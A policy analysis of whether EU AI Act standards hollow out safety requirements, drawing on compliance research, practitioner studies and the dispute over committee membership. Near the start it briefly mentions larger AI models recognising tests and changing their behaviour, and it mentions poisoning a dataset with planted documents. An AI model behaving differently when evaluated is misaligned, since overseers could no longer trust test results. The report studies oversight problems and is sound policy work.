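The triage company can make this reply convincingly. Its software receives the same few kinds of data in every case, produces one of two answers and has no tools to do anything else. The company can test it on past patients from the hospitals that will use it, freeze the version and warn that nobody has tested it on children. It can also block records of patients under 18, so that the limit doesn't depend on a nurse remembering the warning. Such a simple classifier is very unlikely to recognise a test and change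 its behaviour, which removes the most awkward problem with testing larger models.

The reply weakens as the use broadens. An assistant that can browse the web, write programs and run them for hours will meet situations unlike anything in its tests. METR's best guess that Anthropic's models posed little risk rested mainly on what the models could not yet do, so it would need revisiting for each more capable model. The Code requires new assessments when the earlier justification no longer holds.

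The provider also has to be able to enforce the limits. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict the model's tools, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and train the model further, and the company can't take it back. Before publishing the weights, the company would need to know what the model could do after those changes, which is far more than it needs to know about a model it can withdraw.

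## Whether the criteria keep the safety purpose

The triage company could keep excellent records, stay within every limit it set for itself and still sell software that leaves urgent patients waiting. That would be hollowing out, which means replacing a requirement with criteria that a company can meet without reducing the harm the requirement targets.

### The hollowing-out argument

The argument that standards will hollow out the AI Act has four premises:

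1. The absolute wording states the protection that lawmakers intended.
2. The people who draft standards replace it with things a company can document.
3. A company can meet the replacement without providing the protection.
4. The presumption of conformity makes the replacement decisive.

If all four are true, people get less protection than the law promised, from products that officially comply with it.

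Lawmakers may never have intended the absolute words to be taken literally. Parliament and Council both declined to require error-free data without a qualifier, so the protection they enacted was limited from the start. The wording is also an imperfect guide to the purpose, which is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A dataset with many random errors can do little damage, while one with 250 planted documents can be dangerous, so a criterion that departs from "free of errors" may serve the purpose better. The critics' argument still works if it starts from the purpose, but they then have to show that a criterion fails to reduce harm, not merely that it tolerates errors.

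There is some evidence that drafters prefer what companies can document. EN 18286, the only finished AI Act standard, deals mainly with how a provider organises its work. Research that tries to make the Act checkable shows a similar tendency. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's duties into "controls", which examine processes, documents and safeguards, and "tests", which measure how a system behaves. Five of its seven checks on robustness are tests, but all seven on human oversight are controls. For example, an assessor confirms that a person can take over at any time and that nobody can secretly alter the logs. No check measures whether supervisors notice wrong outputs, although Buscemi and colleagues write that supervisors must understand the system's capabilities and limitations. They do not present their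 list as exhaustive.

The European Commission has a rule against standards that consist only of paperwork. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it said it will review finished AI standards with a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under the checklist, tests should be reproducible, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. In February 2025, about a dozen officials used the checklist to review all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. The Commission has since accepted EN 18286, but this is weak evidence of how strictly it will apply the checklist, because Article 17 itself requires a quality management system. Its decisions on the standards for datasets and human oversight will be better evidence.

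The French company Poly Implant Prothèse satisfied its auditors under European medical device law while selling dangerous breast implants. It filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system and audited it regularly, but TÜV announced its visits in advance and the company hid the evidence. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. The Medical Devices Regulation now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

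A weak criterion does harm mainly when it replaces a better check. Defenders of such criteria can argue that a determined fraudster can get around almost any rule, and that an unenforceable rule protects nobody. Suppose that 20 of 100 triage products on sale are dangerous. An unenforceable ban on all errors removes none of them. If a record-keeping standard exposes five, 15 remain, so patients are better off. Without a standard to rely on, however, hospitals might have run their own trials and rejected ten of the 20. If they skip those trials because the products officially comply, 15 dangerous products remain in use instead of ten. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens with AI products.

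The presumption of conformity has less legal force than the argument implies, because the essential requirements still bind the provider and an authority can disprove conformity. Under Article 82 of the Act, an authority that finds a compliant high-risk system dangerous must still make the provider deal with the risk. Parliament or a member state can also object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. In 2015, for example, it restricted its citation of a standard for earth-moving machinery, so that following part of the clause on the driver's view no longer gave a presumption of conformity.

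All these safeguards depend on someone noticing the problem. For most uses listed in Annex III, no outsider examines the system before it goes on sale, and an authority with few staff has little reason to investigate a provider that follows the standard. The provider must still meet the legal requirement, but in practice compliance with the standard may be all that anyone checks.

### Symbolic compliance, audit and ritualism

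The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known theory of how companies come to define the laws that regulate them. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without specifying what employers had to do. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman described how employers responded with visible signs of compliance such as written policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices. Some of these changed little, but they became so common that judges began to treat them as evidence of fair treatment, a pattern she called symbolic compliance.

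Edelman and four colleagues tested part of the theory in 2011 on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer that an employer had complied because it had such procedures, without asking whether they worked. This is good evidence about how judges reasoned, but the procedures might still have reduced discrimination in workplaces. In 2006 Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly compared 708 American workplaces over three decades and found that diversity training did little to bring women and Black employees into management, while making particular people responsible for progress did considerably more. A standard that requires a named person to answer for missed urgent patients may therefore achieve more than one that requires a training course.

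In one respect, the theory applies even more directly to the AI Act than to American employment law. European authorities must presume that a provider complies if it follows a cited standard, whereas American judges chose to defer to employers' procedures.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't inspect everything an organisation does, so they inspect its own systems of control. A separate department may then produce the paperwork while everyone else works as before. People may also change their work to make it easier to audit, for instance by spending time on whatever an auditor can count. Power drew mostly on British examples, including company accounts, hospitals and universities. They make both outcomes plausible but don't establish how common either is.

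Some rules that mainly require planning and paperwork seem to reduce harm. Lori Bennear's 2007 study covered about 31,000 American factories. Fourteen states had laws requiring factories to plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals. Factories under these laws cut their releases more than others did, although the laws often did not require them to carry out the plans. Managers may have found cheap improvements once they had to look for them. An AI provider that has to list its software's hazards might likewise fix some of them without having to meet a numerical limit. But factories had to report their toxic releases in pounds each year, so outsiders could see whether releases had fallen. AI providers publish nothing comparable on the harm their systems cause.

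*Regulating Aged Care* (2007), by John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite, draws on years of research on nursing home inspection in Australia, Britain and the United States. It describes ritualism, in which people follow the accepted procedures but lose sight of the goal. For example, inspectors who want residents to drink enough might require a chart of every drink. Busy nurses might then fill in the whole chart at the end of their shift, and the inspector would find it complete even though a resident was still thirsty.

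More detailed rules do not necessarily prevent this. American nursing homes had to meet more than 500 federal standards, while Australia introduced 31 broad ones in the late 1980s, most of them about results for residents. Researchers found that inspectors agreed more often in Australia. No inspector can keep 500 rules in mind, so each concentrates on different ones, but a team can discuss all 31 with staff and residents. Inspectors can agree and still be wrong, however. In 2016, under a later Australian system with 44 expected outcomes, inspectors found that Oakden, a government-run home in South Australia, met all of them. A year later the state's chief psychiatrist reported neglect and excessive use of restraints at Oakden, and the government closed it.

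### What practitioners say and do

If these theories fit machine learning, the people who handle the data should describe producing records for auditors that they seldom use themselves. Many of the practitioners interviewed for Wang and Groth's *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) did. The researchers spoke to 14 people in the EU between April and December 2025, ten in data roles and four in legal or compliance roles at audit firms. Teams usually wrote their documentation after the work was done, and it soon went out of date. One data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report that explained the technical work in plain language. One engineer's team only drew diagrams of its data's origins "when something goes wrong".

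Responsibility was often unclear. A data analyst recalled that the team had expected the legal department to review certain procedures, while the legal department thought the team was handling them. A compliance specialist described teams that felt free to do as they liked once the lawyers had approved the initial design. No organisation reported having a single set of tools for checking bias that would meet Article 10 of the AI Act.

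Several interviewees said that fixing a model's poor performance for a particular group was hard because nobody had defined what counted as good enough. One called it "a negotiation rather than a quality decision", because the business still wanted the model to go live. A standard could help engineers in that position if it set a fixed limit they could point to, but if it let the provider choose the limit, they would face the same negotiation.

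The interviews also show that legal duties affected how people worked, even where the paperwork was poor. An analyst at a transport company said that fines under the EU's data protection law could bankrupt the company, so staff were "extra careful". When the researchers described a promising dataset of unclear origin, several people said they would block its use despite pressure from managers, though another admitted that the team might try it out anyway.

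The same research group's survey, *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, covers 185 people in 24 EU countries, with recruitment starting in November 2024. Half said they verified data for accuracy and reliability (95% confidence interval 43% to 57%). A colleague may have checked the data for the other half. The checks included ranges and formats, which can't catch a label that is valid but wrong. Respondents described thorough checking as expensive and often did only part of it. A third reported problems with incorrect values, and 41% with missing documentation.

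The most common activity, at 66%, was filling in missing values. This can mean collecting the missing data or estimating them, and estimating improves a dataset's completeness score without adding new facts. Suppose nurses skipped the blood pressure reading for the sickest patients because they had no time. If the triage company fills each gap with the average reading, the dataset will show normal blood pressure for the sickest patients. A standard that measured completeness by counting empty cells would still rate the dataset as complete.

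Practitioners' main reason for working on data quality was its effect on model performance, which 68% mentioned. Work done for this reason should protect people where better performance also means less harm, but not where a model does well on average and badly for a small group. Teams that took steps to represent groups fairly were also more likely to report bias as a problem (correlation 0.58). The researchers think this is more likely because teams take these steps where bias is already visible than because the steps are symbolic, but a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

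Neither study is strong evidence about the AI Act itself. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and events, and large companies are overrepresented (12 of the 14 interviewees worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees). Nobody checked the participants' accounts of their own work against company records. The Act's duties on high-risk data did not yet apply and no AI standard existed, so much of the work they described was compliance with data protection law. The results do suggest that a standard based on records will lead companies to write many records for the audit, but they don't show whether the products are dangerous.

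### Who writes the standards

Companies have an interest in criteria that are easy to meet, so the membership of JTC 21, the committee drafting the AI standards, is contentious. In a count published in January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, classed 55% of the committee's 143 members as representing companies or consultancies. In July it complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

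The European Commission answered with a different count, based on a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 sent out in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The Commission has no official statistics of its own, and the committee's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert.

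Both counts could be right. Suppose a committee of 100 has 40 company employees, 15 consultants and 45 other members. Industry has 55% if the consultants are counted with it, while the others have 60% if the consultants describe themselves as independent. How they should be classified depends on who pays them, which the complainant wanted them to declare. Outsiders can't check, because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login.

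Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. An engineer whose employer pays for two days a week on a draft can do more than a volunteer who reads it before a meeting. But someone from Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, convenes the working group on risk management and quality management, and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU pays ANEC about €1.37 million a year for its standards work in all fields, including AI.

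The Commission considers industry's large role reasonable, because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good argument against barring such people, but a rule could let experts take part and still require them to disclose their employers and clients.

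In their answer, attached to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC address openness but not the count. Their rules restrict working documents to the bodies cooperating in the work. The two organisations point to the public enquiry and to unusual efforts to inform people about the AI standards through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. According to a letter from the European Ombudsman, the Commission had earlier told the complainant that it could not release minutes for reasons of "personal data protection and copyright".

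They also disagree about when a standard becomes law. The Commission argues that the European Court of Justice's ruling on the public interest in disclosing harmonised standards covers only those already cited, because a draft has no legal effect. It also argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies commercially. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's President, noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

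Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She considered that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she stressed that procedures for designing such important measures should be transparent. The suggestions the European Ombudsman publicised on 27 November do not bind the Commission.

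The outcome weakens the claim that nobody checks what the committee produces, but it leaves the complaint about secrecy largely unanswered. The committee's minutes would be especially useful for judging hollowing out. If a limit on label errors appeared in one draft and vanished from the next, the minutes might show whether a company had objected to the cost or a statistician had shown that the limit was meaningless, which nobody could tell from the finished standard alone.

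The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new Standardisation Regulation includes requirements on transparency and inclusivity (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). It is also meant to widen participation for smaller firms and let other standards organisations contribute (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The proposal will probably come too late for the first AI standards, most of which should be finished before Parliament and Council can adopt it.

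### Five questions for each case

The table compares the main cases on five questions, which are this report's own and do not come from any law or standard. A criterion is more likely to keep its safety purpose if it measures something closely tied to the harm, if someone other than the regulated company sets the limit, if the company still has a duty to do better when it is within the limit, and if the criterion becomes stricter as methods improve. The fifth question is whether a dangerous product could still meet the criterion.

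| Case | Does the measure track harm? | Who sets the limit? | Does a duty remain below it? | Does it tighten as methods improve? | Could a dangerous product pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect fragments in food (US) | No, it tracks what good producers can't avoid | FDA | Yes, to keep defects as low as feasible | If the FDA revises it | Yes on the count alone, but the FDA can still act |
| Cancer-causing drug residues in meat (US) | Yes, if the test measures the right substance | FDA | Not for residues the test misses | Only if the FDA approves a better test | Yes, as with carbadox |
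| *Listeria* in ready-to-eat food (EU) | Yes | EU law | Yes, hygiene duties | Only if the EU amends it | Yes, if few packs are contaminated |
| "Sterile" devices (EU) | Yes | CEN | Yes, to reduce risks as far as possible | No | Rarely, if the process is valid |
| Training data (China) | Weakly, since 31 risks count equally | A state committee | Yes, to filter all the data | No | Yes |
| Quality management, EN 18286 (EU) | No, it tracks procedures | Mostly the provider | Yes, the rest of the AI Act | Only if the provider tightens its limits | Yes |
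| Risk management, prEN 18228 (EU draft) | Yes | The provider | Yes, to reduce risks as far as technically feasible | Partly, through the state of the art | Yes, if the provider's limit is lax |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose models (EU) | Partly, through dangerous capabilities | The provider | Yes, monitoring and new assessments | Yes, testing must be state of the art | Yes, if tests miss an ability |

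The clearest difference between the older cases and the European AI documents is that food producers and device makers do not choose how many insect fragments or surviving microbes are acceptable, while AI providers set their own limits. An outside limit isn't enough to ensure safety, though. The Chinese committee set firm percentages, but meeting them is weak evidence that a system is safe.

A limit can be sound even if it never tightens. The one-in-a-million level for sterile devices has stayed the same for decades, and there is little reason to lower it, because it is defined in terms of the harm and already makes that harm very rare. Tightening matters more for food defects or dataset errors, where the limit reflects what producers can manage at the time.

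In almost every case, a duty still applies below the limit, and on paper the AI Act's is as demanding as any. Its value depends on whether someone checks compliance. FDA inspectors can do so by visiting a factory. An AI authority could ask the triage company for its data and test the software on new patients, but it would need doctors, engineers and a reason to start an investigation.

A dangerous product could pass in nearly every row, so it also matters how soon anyone would find out. When contaminated salmon makes people ill, laboratories can compare the bacteria from different patients and trace them to one factory. If triage software leaves a woman with a heart attack waiting, her death may look like the result of an ordinary misjudgement in a busy emergency department. A hospital would see the pattern only if it tracked what happened to patients the software had marked as able to wait.
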